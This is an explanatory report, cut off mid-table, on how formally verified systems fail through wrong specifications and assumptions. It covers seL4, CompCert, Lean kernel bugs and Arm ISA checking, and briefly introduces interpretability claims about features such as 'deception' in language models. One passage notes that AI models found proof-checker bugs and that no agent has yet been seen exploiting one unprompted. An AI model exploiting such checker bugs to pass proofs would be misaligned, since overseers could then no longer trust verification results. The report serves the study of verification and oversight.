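# Specification errors in verified systems and in formal claims about AI internals

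## What does a proof of correctness leave to trust?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, chip or protocol behaves as a written description requires. Unlike testing, which tries some inputs, a proof covers all of them. Hillel Wayne's *Let's Prove Leftpad* gives the example of an addition function that subtracts when its two inputs are 12976 and 14867. Someone testing random pairs of 16-bit integers would need about 500 million tries for a 10% chance of hitting the bad pair, but any attempt to prove the function correct would fail. Such proofs are long and people make mistakes in them, so engineers write them in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle, checks each step.

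The written description is the specification. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) divides it into the properties that the system must have and the assumptions about its environment, such as the network and the file system. A correctness theorem therefore has the form "if the assumptions hold, every run of the program has the property". The proof assistant checks that this follows, but it cannot check either part of the specification against what people wanted, because it has no access to their intentions. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

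### Sorting a list

The obvious property to prove about a function that sorts a list of numbers is that its output is in order: for any two positions i < j, the element at i is at most the element at j. The Coq course notes *Sorting algorithms* define a function that ignores its input and returns the empty list, then prove in one line that its output is always in order. The proof is sound, because an empty list has no two elements that could be out of order, but the property omits the requirement that the output be a rearrangement of the input. A textbook chapter, *Insertion Sort*, states the full property of a sorting function f: for every list l, f(l) is a permutation of l and f(l) is sorted. The permutation requirement is also insufficient alone, since a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies it.

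The insertion sort proof in the course notes also needs the assumption that the ordering is total, meaning that for any x and y, either x ≤ y or y ≤ x. Whole numbers satisfy this, but floating-point numbers do not, because they include a "not a number" value for which every such comparison is false. The theorem therefore does not cover running the verified function on a list containing that value, even though the code and the proof are unchanged.

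The repaired specification could still be wrong because, as *Insertion Sort* puts it, "you can't prove that you have the right specification". As a partial check, the chapter defines "sorted" in two ways, one comparing neighbours and the other comparing any two positions, and asks the reader to prove that the definitions agree. This catches a mistake in either definition, but it would not have caught the missing permutation requirement, because both definitions concern only order.

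Some wrong statements are exposed when people try to prove them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample, and the checker will never accept a proof of the statement. Since a property that is too strong tends to block the proof in this way and one that is too weak does not, we would expect the property errors in finished, verified systems to be mostly omissions and weaknesses.

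For a large system, the property is often a whole second description of the system, called an abstract specification, which is shorter and less detailed than the code. The proof then shows that the code refines the specification, meaning that every behaviour of the code is one the specification allows. In symbols, the theorem is B(C) ⊆ B(A), where B(C) is the set of behaviours of the code and B(A) is the set the specification allows. Suppose the specification requires a list of people in order of age. It allows either order for two people who are both forty, so a program that always picks the same order still refines it. The seL4 proof connects the kernel's binary code to an abstract specification by refinement. Anything true of every run the specification allows is therefore true of every run of the kernel, including anything the specification requires by mistake.

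### Leftpad

The sorting problem also appears in code that people have proved correct. The function leftpad adds padding characters to the left of a string until it reaches a given length, so padding "foo" to length five with exclamation marks gives "!!foo". Wayne invited proofs of leftpad and collected 22, in 20 systems. His specification has three parts: the output's length is the larger of the given length and the original string's length, the prefix consists only of padding, and the suffix is the original string.

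The programmer Luke Plant ran four of the verified versions on text outside the basic English character set, as he recounts in *breaking provably correct leftpad*. He padded each input to ten places with dashes, and these are some of the counts:

| Input | Dashes expected | Java | Haskell and Lean | Rust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| résumé, each é stored as one code point | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
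| résumé, each é stored as e plus an accent | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A treble clef | 9 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| A Hebrew letter with three marks | 9 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The versions measure "length" differently. Haskell and Lean count Unicode code points, Java counts 16-bit units, and the Rust version counts bytes because of how Plant called it. He admits he chose the conversion that made Rust look worst, and that the other one would have matched Haskell and Lean. An unverified Swift version written by ChatGPT got all six of his inputs right, because Swift's strings count characters as a reader perceives them.

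The proofs are all correct, but they establish the length equation for whatever "length" each language supplies, while Plant wanted text that lines up on a screen. Wayne explains why nobody proved the stronger property in *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), published in his newsletter Computer Things. Proving it would require reasoning about Unicode, whose core specification runs to 1,243 pages. The property may also be impossible to write down, since whether readers perceive two lines as aligned can depend on the font. Wayne finds the second problem common when a property involves a human concept rather than a computational one.

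### Five places where a verified system can fail

The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the proof to apply to the running system. Fonseca and colleagues include the specification, the verification tools (prover, compiler, build system) and the infrastructure underneath (libraries, operating system, hardware). The verification boundary separates code covered by checked proofs from code trusted without them. Wayne sorts failures into invalid proofs, wrong properties and wrong assumptions. Treating faults in the proof checker and in code outside the verification boundary as separate categories makes five.

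A property error is a stated property that is wrong, too weak, or missing something people wanted, as with the empty list and leftpad. In an assumption error, the property is right but a premise of the proof is false. Wayne's example for leftpad is a request to pad "foo" to a length of 10³⁰⁰, which no machine has the memory to store. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what its developers take on trust, including some 340 lines of ARM assembly, about 1,200 lines of boot code, the hardware, and the correct behavior of any device that can write to memory directly. Their confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model captures every channel through which information could leak. The developers say that it does not, since the proof leaves out timing channels.

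A proof can be incomplete or missing altogether. Provers have a command that accepts a step without proof for the time being (`sorry` in Lean, `Admitted` in Coq), and if someone forgets to replace it, the step stays unproved. Wayne had to withdraw a leftpad entry in Python after its author explained that it only ran random tests. A complete proof can also be of a vacuous property, one that holds only because, say, its precondition never occurs. And a valid proof may be of a related theorem instead of the intended one. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code, and Xena reports that in around 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

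Bugs in proof checkers used to be mostly a theoretical worry. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel, the small component that checks every proof, accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel skipped a type check in one case. A week-old copy of nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the same proof because of an unrelated bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic, Lawrence Paulson, who works on Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a prover's kernel. Two days later de Moura reported some. An OpenAI system had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

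Lean's developers responded by verifying the checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker proved to accept only what has a model in set theory, and con-ron, a Rust translation proved to refine con-leche's algorithm. Bugs in the compiler or runtime beneath con-leche remain possible, but running both checkers guards against them because the two are unlikely to share a bug. Bugs outside the kernel can also cause trouble. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed with its usual marks of success because of a bug in how it cuts up strings.

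These cases are easy to overrate. The Collatz exploit required sending a declaration to the kernel by an unusual route, which an engineer doing ordinary proofs is unlikely to take by accident. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) confirms a short spike in checker bugs in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them, but has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked. The seL4 developers say that anyone worried about their proof should worry about its assumptions instead, and Wayne considers prover bugs far rarer than the other causes.

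The Riemann hypothesis shows how carefully formal proofs are now checked. After Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of it in November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that experts had vetted the statement, that the code compiled, that the theorem proved was exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a leftover placeholder. The remaining place for a software system to fail is in its network, disk and users, which a theorem of pure mathematics doesn't have.

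In Verdi, a framework for verified distributed systems, the server received client requests through a thin layer of unverified code. The programmers of that layer expected one call to the operating system to return a whole request. When a call returned only part of one, the server tried to decode the fragment and crashed.

How often a specification is wrong depends on whether false assumptions count as specification errors. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems. They place two in the specification, three in the verification tools and eleven in the "shim layer", their name for the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system. They describe every shim-layer bug as a mismatch between what the layer did and what the verified code expected of it, which Wayne would call a wrong assumption. The specification is at fault in at most two of the 16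 bugs if only wrong properties count, and in thirteen if false assumptions about the shim layer count too. Some bugs can't be sorted this way even in principle. A well-known flaw in binary search arose because programmers reasoned as if integers were unlimited, when machine integers overflow, and Wayne concedes that it can equally well be called a wrong property or a broken assumption.

### The parts of a language model

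Training, rather than a programmer, sets a neural network's weights, which often number in the billions and stay fixed while the model runs. The intermediate numbers the network computes for a given input are its activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. In a transformer, the standard design, this vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds another vector to it. The running total at each token's position is the residual stream.

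A typical layer adds to the stream twice. Attention copies information from other positions in the text, for instance from a name to a later pronoun. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the layer turns the stream x into x′ = x + Attention(x), and then into x″ = x′ + MLP(x′).

Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. It usually studies features. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as the French language or a bug in code. A circuit is a subset of the model's components that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to separate them. A sparse autoencoder describes a state of the model by rebuilding an activation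 vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder imitates a step of computation by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input, also through a few active features. Both are replacement networks that only approximate the original.

Researchers test whether a feature affects a model's output by setting the feature to zero, increasing it, or replacing it with its value from a run on different text, then observing how the output changes. A feature that activates on French text may only be correlated with French. If removing it stops the model from writing French, that is stronger evidence that the feature affects the output, at least for the inputs tested.

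Proving or refuting the claim that "this feature represents deception" requires a written specification of which activations count as the feature being on, what counts as deception, and for which inputs the two must occur together. A proof would show that the network meets this specification, even if the specification didn't capture what anyone meant by deception.

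## Where did errors turn up in a verified kernel and a verified compiler?

The seL4 kernel and CompCert, a verified C compiler, are good places to look for specification errors. People have used and tested both for well over a decade, and developers and outside researchers have published what went wrong.

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so one bug in it can damage anything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a deliberately small kernel, with roughly 10,000 lines of code. It manages memory, passes messages between programs and decides which program runs next. Other jobs, such as controlling a network card, happen outside it. A program can use an object, such as a page of memory, only if it holds a capability for that object, which works like a key.

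### Four descriptions of one kernel

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, explain how the seL4 proof links four descriptions of the kernel:

- The abstract specification gives the effect of each kernel call but not the method. Its scheduler, the part that chooses which thread (a running program or part of one) goes next, may pick any thread that is ready, or an idle thread.
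- The executable specification gives the method. Its scheduler searches queues of ready threads from the highest priority down. The team wrote this version in Haskell, a language that both kernel developers and proof engineers could work with, and translated it automatically into Isabelle.
- The C code does the same job with pointers and arrays, for speed.
- The binary is the machine code that the compiler produces from the C.

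A, E and C denote the first three. The team proved that E refines A and that C refines E, so B(C) ⊆ B(E) ⊆ B(A). A later, mostly automatic proof shows that the binary refines the C code.

Each refinement proof uses forward simulation. The team defines a relation R that pairs states of the detailed version with states of the abstract one. They then show that if R pairs s with σ, and the detailed version can step from s to s′, the abstract version can step from σ to some σ′ that R pairs with s′. If R also pairs the starting states, every run of the detailed version has a matching run of the abstract one. User programs can do anything in this model, so the result covers buggy and malicious ones.

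Most of the labour went into proving over 150 invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every kernel call, such as "every reference points to an object of the right type". The team spent 2.2 person-years designing and coding the kernel and about 20 on the proof, including 9 on tools and methods that others could reuse.

### What the refinement proofs caught

Proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes fixed bugs in algorithms or design, and the others made the proof easier. Klein and colleagues report this split only for both specifications combined, so the number of bugs fixed in the abstract specification is unknown.

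Typical bugs were missing checks on input from user programs, side effects that broke an invariant partway through an operation, and overconfident assumptions about what was true at some point in the code. Simple typos were also surprisingly common, even though the team had already run real user programs on the executable specification in a simulator. Such mistakes could often crash the kernel or open a security hole.

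Before the proof about the C code began in earnest, student projects and a port to Intel processors had turned up 16 defects in that code. The proof found 144 more, so testing and use had caught a tenth of the total. None of the 144 was a deep flaw, because the programmers had written the C from a design that the first proof had already checked. For example, the interrupt controller on ARM chips returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active. Most of the code tested for that value, but one place tested for zero.

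The C proof also led the team to change the specifications. They made 44 changes for convenience and 34 to state limits of the implementation that users of the kernel needed to know, such as the maximum size of address space identifiers. In those 34 cases, the code could not meet the original specification, so the team could not complete the proof without changing one or the other.

Proving refinement is therefore a good way to find places where the specification and the code disagree, but it cannot reveal a mistake they share. The seL4 team reduced this risk somewhat by writing the abstract specification by hand, semi-independently of the Haskell version, so that a misunderstanding in one might show up as a conflict with the other.

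### Testing the specification by proving things about it

Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a cynic might say a proof like this only shows the code to have no more bugs than its specification. They therefore write down what users want as a separate property and prove that the abstract specification has it. For many properties, refinement then implies that the code has the property too. This takes much less work than proving the property directly on the code. The proof of integrity, the property that no program can change data without permission, took 7.4 person-months, and they estimate that a direct proof would have needed at least ten times as much effort.

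The integrity theorem starts from a policy p, which lists the kinds of authority that each group of programs has over the others. Suppose the kernel is in state s, where no group has more authority than p allows, and a kernel call takes it to state s′. The theorem guarantees that s and s′ differ only in ways that p allows the running program to cause. A companion theorem shows that no group has more authority than p allows in s′ either, so the guarantee also holds for later calls. The companion theorem requires a policy under which no untrusted group can pass authority to another.

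Confidentiality is harder to state, because comparing s with s′ shows what changed but not what a program learned. The team therefore compares two runs. The runs start from states that agree on everything a partition P, meaning an isolated group of programs, may observe. If the policy lets the currently running partition inform P, the states must also agree on everything that partition may observe. They may differ anywhere else. After one step of each run, the two resulting states must still agree on everything P may observe. If they don't, information has reached P from somewhere it shouldn't.

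Ordinary refinement does not preserve this kind of property. Klein and colleagues give a small example, in which a specification allows a public variable v1 to be either 0 or 1. A programmer implements it like this, where v2 is secret:

`if (v2) v1 = 0; else v1 = 1;`

The specification allows every run of this program, so the program refines the specification, yet anyone who reads v1 learns about v2. Refinement does not rule out this leak because it concerns single runs, and confidentiality depends on pairs of runs. A specification that lets the scheduler pick any ready thread allows the same kind of leak. The team had to write a version of the abstract specification without such visible choices and repair the earlier proofs to match. That took 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months they spent on confidentiality.

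The effort exposed several information channels, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The original scheduler let events in one partition influence which partition ran next, so a program in one could signal to a program in another. The team changed the kernel to run the partitions in a fixed rotation and apply priorities only within each partition. They dealt with other channels by adding conditions to the theorem. For example, seL4 does not properly isolate one partition's interrupts from another's, so the theorem applies only if the system disables every interrupt except the timer's and device drivers poll their devices instead.

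Klein and colleagues do not count these channels as code defects, because seL4 is a general-purpose kernel and people can now use the theorem to configure it for isolation. That seems fair as a description of the code. But the original specification was too weak for anyone who wanted isolation, and completing the functional correctness proof had not revealed this.

Timing is an even clearer omission. The designers meant seL4 to suit real-time systems, such as medical implants, which must respond within a fixed time. The functional correctness proof shows that every kernel call eventually finishes, but it sets no limit on how long the call takes. When the team analysed the binary's worst case, they found delays of about one second. Much of the delay came from code for deleting objects, which ran too long without checking for interrupts. After several redesigns, the team could guarantee that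 a program would receive an interrupt within 481 microseconds. Re-proving one of the changes, to the scheduler, took nine person-months.

### The kernel's record since 2009

The seL4 developers report on their page *seL4 Proofs* that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since they finished the functional correctness proof in 2009. That covers more than 15 years of testing and use, with hundreds of tests running on every code change. They have also had no integrity defects in verified code since finishing that proof. But they have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and assumptions about the hardware and compiler. Kernel configurations without a proof, such as the multicore one, have had defects too.

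The count of zero is the project's own, and it covers only functional correctness defects, which are places where the code departs from its specification. It therefore excludes cases where the specification itself was wrong. The developers look for those cases by testing verified code to confirm that it does what they intended, which they describe as testing the specification. They don't report how often such tests have shown the specification to be wrong. They also accept that users may expect things that no proof yet covers.

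Klein and colleagues report that the formal model wrongly assumes an interrupt never arrives while the kernel has masked it (told the hardware to hold it back). One development board frequently sent such interrupts anyway. Under the model, the code that handles them can never run, so a programmer who trusted the model would delete it, and the proof would still hold. Fixing the error means changing the model to include the board's faulty behaviour.

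The timing channels that the confidentiality proof leaves out are harder to deal with. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks of 2018 made such channels famous. The hardware model does not represent time, and it includes little detail about caches, the small fast memories that keep recently used data. Klein and colleagues point out that the proof does give some protection against hidden hardware state. If the kernel reads such state and the value reaches a partition, it appears in the proof as an unexplained choice, which the team has to deal with. If the kernel never touches the state, perhaps because it belongs to an undocumented feature of the chip, the proof does not reveal it. Two partitions could then use it to communicate even though the theorem is true of the model.

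### What CompCert's theorem promises

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into assembly, a textual form of the processor's instructions. A bug in the compiler can turn a correct program into a wrong one. Xavier Leroy and his collaborators wrote most of CompCert in Coq, together with a proof that its output matches its input. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) state the theorem in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. If CompCert successfully compiles a program S into assembly code T, and S never runs into undefined behaviour, then T's observable behaviour, such as its sequence of calls to system libraries, is one that S allows. In the earlier notation, this is B(T) ⊆ B(S).

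Both conditions allow failures that the theorem does not rule out. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, much as the function that always returns an empty list satisfied the requirement that its output be in order. In practice, this means a compiler can stop with an internal error on a valid program without violating the theorem.

Undefined behaviour is C's term for actions on which the language standard places no requirements, such as reading past the end of an array. The 1999 standard has 191 kinds, and the theorem doesn't cover programs that do any of them. Campbell (2012), in *An Executable Semantics for CompCert C*, explains why this is risky. CompCert's proof relies on a formal semantics, a set of rules that define what C programs mean, and a program counts as undefined if the rules give it no meaning. If someone forgets the rule for a legitimate feature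 of C, every program that uses the feature becomes undefined, and the compiler can translate it into anything without contradicting the theorem. The proof won't reveal the omission, because leaving out a rule makes the proof easier.

Campbell looked for omissions by turning the rules into an interpreter, a program that runs C code one step at a time. He proved that each step of the interpreter agrees with the original rules, then ran ordinary test programs through it. If a well-behaved program got stuck, a rule was probably missing. In earlier work on Clight, one of the languages that CompCert uses internally, the same approach had exposed an omission involving pointers to functions. Testing with the full input language revealed bugs in both the semantics and the compiler. Leroy later added an interpreter to CompCert.

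The theorem also covers only the middle steps in turning source text into a running program. Earlier steps turn the text into a tree-shaped data structure. Significant parts of the parser and type checker have proofs, but elaboration, which simplifies the tree and adds type information, has no proof. The verified part of the compiler produces a list of instructions as a data structure. Unverified code expands some of these into several real instructions and prints everything as text, which an ordinary assembler and linker turn into a binary.

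### Six processor-years of random programs

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes one of the largest tests of CompCert. The team used Csmith, their tool for generating random C programs. Each program avoids undefined behaviour and ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums. They didn't need to know the correct checksum in advance, because if two differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake, and a majority vote usually showed which.

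Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source ones. Every compiler they tested, CompCert included, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The first silent error in CompCert involved this function:

`int bar (unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }`

The expression `1 && x` is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. When compiled with CompCert for PowerPC processors, it returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer moved the conversions between number types, where such mistakes are easy to make, into the verified part.

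Two more bugs caused CompCert to emit a PowerPC instruction with −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which is too small to hold it. CompCert's formal description of the instruction didn't limit the number's size, because the developers expected the assembler to reject anything too large. The assembler did, so no wrong program resulted. These two bugs are better classed as an assumption error, although Yang and colleagues describe the bugs they found as lying in CompCert's unproved parts. The verified code generator did what its proof required, but the proof used an incomplete description of the processor.

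Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's optimiser, the compiler's middle stage, though every other compiler they tested had some there. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith had found no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, tested CompCert again after it had gained several new features. He ran a million random programs through version 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, the second time making heavy use of its new function inliner, which replaces calls to a function with copies of its body. He found no miscompilation by CompCert in either round, though the first exposed a bug in GCC. Leroy replied that Csmith had nevertheless found "a bunch of nasty missing cases" in which CompCert stopped with an internal error, which the theorem permits.

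These results are strong evidence for the parts of C that Csmith exercises. The 2011 version generated no floating-point numbers, strings, unions or recursive functions. It was designed to stress the optimiser, the part of CompCert with the most thorough proof.

### The errors that remained

Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed later bugs in CompCert and in CompCert-KVX, a version with extra optimisations and support for the KVX processor. The table sorts the errors they describe by where they arose.

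| Where | Error | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Front-end elaboration | `sizeof` measured a global array instead of the local one with the same name | Wrong code |
| Front-end elaboration | Unnamed fields in structures and unions started with different values than in other compilers | Different behaviour |
| C semantics | After a write to part of an uninitialised word, the written bits still counted as undefined | No known wrong code |
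| Instruction semantics | On three processor families, descriptions omitted registers that some operations overwrite | Apparently no wrong code |
| Instruction semantics | A special KVX load had the wrong result for some invalid addresses | Could justify a faulty optimisation |
| Expansion into real instructions | Memory copying mishandled overlapping register choices on four processor families | Wrong code |
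| Expansion into real instructions | Memory copying ignored alignment on one processor family | Assembler rejected the output |
| Expansion into real instructions | KVX stack allocation was faulty | Harmful only with very large stack frames or many parameters |
| Assembly printing | Some multiply-and-add instructions had their operands in the wrong order | Wrong code |
| Assembly printing | "nand" came out as "and" on the KVX | Wrong code |

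The clear cases of wrong code all come from elaboration, expansion and printing, which are unverified. Most of the bugs were at the end, where CompCert expands and prints instructions. Monniaux and Boulmé found none in the verified parts. They consider the printing and expansion bugs ordinary software engineering problems, which systematic tests of every instruction would catch. They also found no bugs from Coq's translation of the compiler into executable code, or from the axioms that connect it to unverified helper code, although academics give these much more attention.

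An elaboration bug can be classified as a bug in unverified code, because nobody proved the elaboration step correct, or as a specification error, because elaboration determines which program the theorem is about. In the `sizeof` case, the programmer wrote a program with a four-element array, but CompCert correctly compiled a program with a three-element array.

The errors in instruction semantics did less damage, but they could have stayed hidden until someone changed the compiler. When a program calls a function, many processors keep the return address in a register. If the function calls no others, the compiler can save time by leaving the address there instead of storing it in memory. CompCert's descriptions of some operations omitted the fact that those operations overwrite this register. The omission was harmless at the time because CompCert used the shortcut only on PowerPC, which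 did not have the problem. If a developer had added the shortcut for the affected processors, every proof would still have succeeded, and the compiled functions could have returned to the wrong place.

The error in the KVX load came from two meanings of "invalid address". According to the processor's manual, this kind of load returns 0 if the address is invalid, and the CompCert-KVX developers wrote that into their semantics. On the processor, an address is invalid if it lies outside the pages of memory that the program may use, but in CompCert's model it is invalid if it lies outside the particular block that the program allocated. An address just past the end of a block can therefore be invalid in the model but valid on the processor, which then returns whatever is stored there. The developers corrected the semantics by making the result for invalid addresses "undefined", so that no proof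 could rely on its being 0.

CompCert still relied on some doubtful assumptions in 2022. For example, its model assumes that a request for memory always succeeds, so a verified optimisation could in theory remove a program's check for running out of memory. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no optimisation that did this.

### Compiling the verified kernel with the verified compiler

The original seL4 proof stopped at the C code and trusted the compiler. The seL4 team tried CompCert, a verified compiler, which seemed an obvious way to remove that assumption. CompCert needed only minor changes to the source, but the resulting kernel crashed. The fault was in seL4's linker scripts, the instructions for assembling the compiled pieces into one program. They relied on GCC behavior that the C standard does not guarantee. Klein and colleagues call this easy to fix and no fault of CompCert's. Neither project's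 theorem covered the linker scripts, so both proofs could be correct despite the bug.

A deeper problem is that seL4 and CompCert seem to use different semantics for C. In places, such as the code that manages page tables, seL4 treats an ordinary integer as a memory address. The C standard effectively forbids this, but kernel programmers do it deliberately and most compilers translate it as they expect. The seL4 team wrote their C semantics to allow it, but they understand CompCert's semantics to follow the standard strictly, which would make the same code undefined.

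The seL4 proof shows that the abstract specification allows every behaviour the kernel's source code has under seL4's semantics. CompCert's theorem shows that every behaviour of the compiled kernel is one the source has under CompCert's semantics, provided that the source has no undefined behaviour under those semantics. To conclude that the compiled kernel meets the specification, someone would have to show that this condition holds and that every behaviour the source has under CompCert's semantics is also one it has under seL4's. The kernel's casts from integers to addresses violate the condition, so CompCert's theorem does not apply to the kernel, even though CompCert appears to translate it correctly.

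Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, who leads seL4's design, giving a similar reason for avoiding CompCert. The two projects use different logics, and his team could not be sure that both made the same assumptions about C.

The team instead compiled the kernel with GCC and checked the output, which amounts to proving B(T) ⊆ B₁(K) directly. One tool converts each function in the binary into a logical formula, using a formal model of the ARM processor. Automatic provers then check that the formula refines the corresponding C function, as interpreted by seL4's semantics. The provers can use invariants from the earlier proofs, which helps where the kernel deliberately breaks the C standard.

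At a moderate optimisation level, the check succeeded for every function that the original proof had covered, except the low-level hardware functions that the proof had always assumed to be correct. At GCC's next level up, it had succeeded for 214 of 266 functions by 2014. The check found no compiler bugs, but it found several small mismatches between seL4's model of C and GCC's, none of which had led to incorrect behaviour. The guarantee now depends on the checking tool and the ARM model instead of GCC and the linker. The ARM model's developers tested it extensively against real chips.

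## What has hardware verification learned about wrong specifications?

The proofs about seL4 and CompCert both rely on descriptions of the processor, and parts of those descriptions were wrong in both projects. Chip designers check new processors against similar descriptions, so they have had to work out how to check the descriptions too.

### Comparing a processor with its manual

An instruction set architecture (ISA) defines the instructions that software can use on a processor, and the registers and memory they act on. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, models the ISA as a function that takes the contents of registers and memory and returns their contents one instruction later. The circuit design, or microarchitecture, is another function, which advances the processor by one clock cycle. The microarchitecture also includes state that software cannot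 read directly, such as that of the caches, and it often works on several instructions at once.

To compare the two, engineers look at the cycles in which an instruction retires, meaning that its results become visible to software. If at most one instruction can retire per cycle, the design implements the ISA correctly when two conditions hold from every starting state:

- The contents of registers and memory at those cycles follow exactly the sequence that the ISA gives.
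- Those contents do not change in any other cycle.

Neither condition limits how long an operation takes. Reineke's example is a processor that takes 32 cycles to divide, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. It meets both conditions, but someone who timed it could learn something about the divisor.

Engineers at Arm had found design bugs in two microcontrollers with a bounded model checker, a tool that examines every possible run up to a fixed number of cycles. *Defining interfaces between hardware and software* (Reid, 2019) explains that extending this method meant writing and maintaining the whole instruction set in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Arm's existing description was a manual for human readers. Reid was already converting the manual into a form a computer could run, and he wrote a translator from that form to Verilog. *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors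 with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the combined method, which Arm had used on five commercial processors by 2019.

### Running the manual

The manuals for Arm's application processors (for phones and servers) and its microcontrollers had over 6,000 pages and more than 50,000 lines of pseudocode. Reid (2016), in *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture*, reports that fixing syntax and type errors changed about 12% of those lines, though few of these errors would have confused a human reader. Elsewhere the pseudocode had a comment where code should have been. There was no pseudocode for the basic cycle of fetching, decoding and executing an instruction, so Reid had to assemble it from English sentences scattered through the manual.

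He then ran Arm's conformance tests, programs that check whether a processor follows the architecture. There were over 11,000 for 64-bit application processors and over 3,500 for microcontrollers. The microcontroller specification eventually passed all the tests he ran, and the application processor specification passed all but 1% to 2% in two areas. These figures leave out tests of debugging and multiprocessor features, which make up nearly half of the total.

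One failing test led Reid to a place where the English text and the pseudocode disagreed. The test had originally followed the pseudocode, while Arm's reference simulator followed the English. Someone had noticed the conflict and changed the test to match the simulator. When Reid asked, the architects said the pseudocode had been right, which meant that the text, the simulator and the changed test were all wrong.

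Other methods found different kinds of error. Random sequences of instructions exposed a mistake in a microcontroller instruction that reports the security status of a memory address. Reid also traced how data moved through the specification to see whether secure data could reach non-secure code. This exposed places where the pseudocode did not do what the architects intended, and others where the intended behaviour was itself insecure because nobody had thought of a particular attack. A test suite could not have revealed an insecure intention if its tests expected the same behaviour.

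Model checking against five processors then in development found many bugs in the processors but none in the published part of the specification. It did show that Reid's team had misread the rule for instructions that Arm's manual marks as UNPREDICTABLE. For these, the processor may do almost anything that software at its privilege level could do. The team had assumed that such an instruction does nothing if it is conditional and its condition is false, but the architects had recently decided otherwise. Tests had not caught the mistake because almost any behaviour counts as correct for these instructions.

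Reid does not give a total for the specification errors in this work, but he does for the next stage. Reid's *Who guards the guards?* (2017) describes a second, higher-level specification of the microcontroller architecture, made of rules that processor designers can review without being experts in formal verification. Under one rule, a processor can leave "lockup", a state it enters after certain serious faults, only through a reset, entry to debugging, or an exception of higher priority. An automatic prover checks that the pseudocode allows no other way out. The rules exposed twelve bugs, two of them security bugs, in the original specification, which had already been tested extensively.

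Reid's checking of the pseudocode against rules resembles the seL4 team's proofs that their abstract specification has integrity and confidentiality. In both cases, people found errors by stating what they wanted a second time, in a different form. The rules and the pseudocode could still contain the same mistake, so Reid took care to keep them from sharing a source of error.

### Vacuous properties

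Hardware engineers also check properties of individual circuits, such as one that decides which of several devices may use a shared connection. A natural requirement is that every request is eventually followed by a grant. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, this is

G(request → F grant)

where G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". A model checker confirms the property if the circuit always grants requests, but it also confirms it if no request ever occurs. In that case the circuit could be incapable of granting anything.

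Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM gave the first formal treatment of this problem in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997). In their experience, typically 20% of properties held vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They also wrote that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The circuit might have a bug that blocks requests, the property might name the wrong signal, or the engineers might have assumed an input that makes requests impossible. The 20% covers all of these uninformative passes early in a project. Only some came from errors in the property, and the group did not report how many cases had each cause.

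The detection method replaces part of the property with whatever constant makes the property hardest to satisfy, then runs the model checker again. If the stronger version also holds, the part that was replaced made no difference. Ben-David and Kupferman (2013), in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, work through both replacements for a property of this form:

| Replacement | Stronger property | Meaning if it holds |
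| --- | --- | --- |
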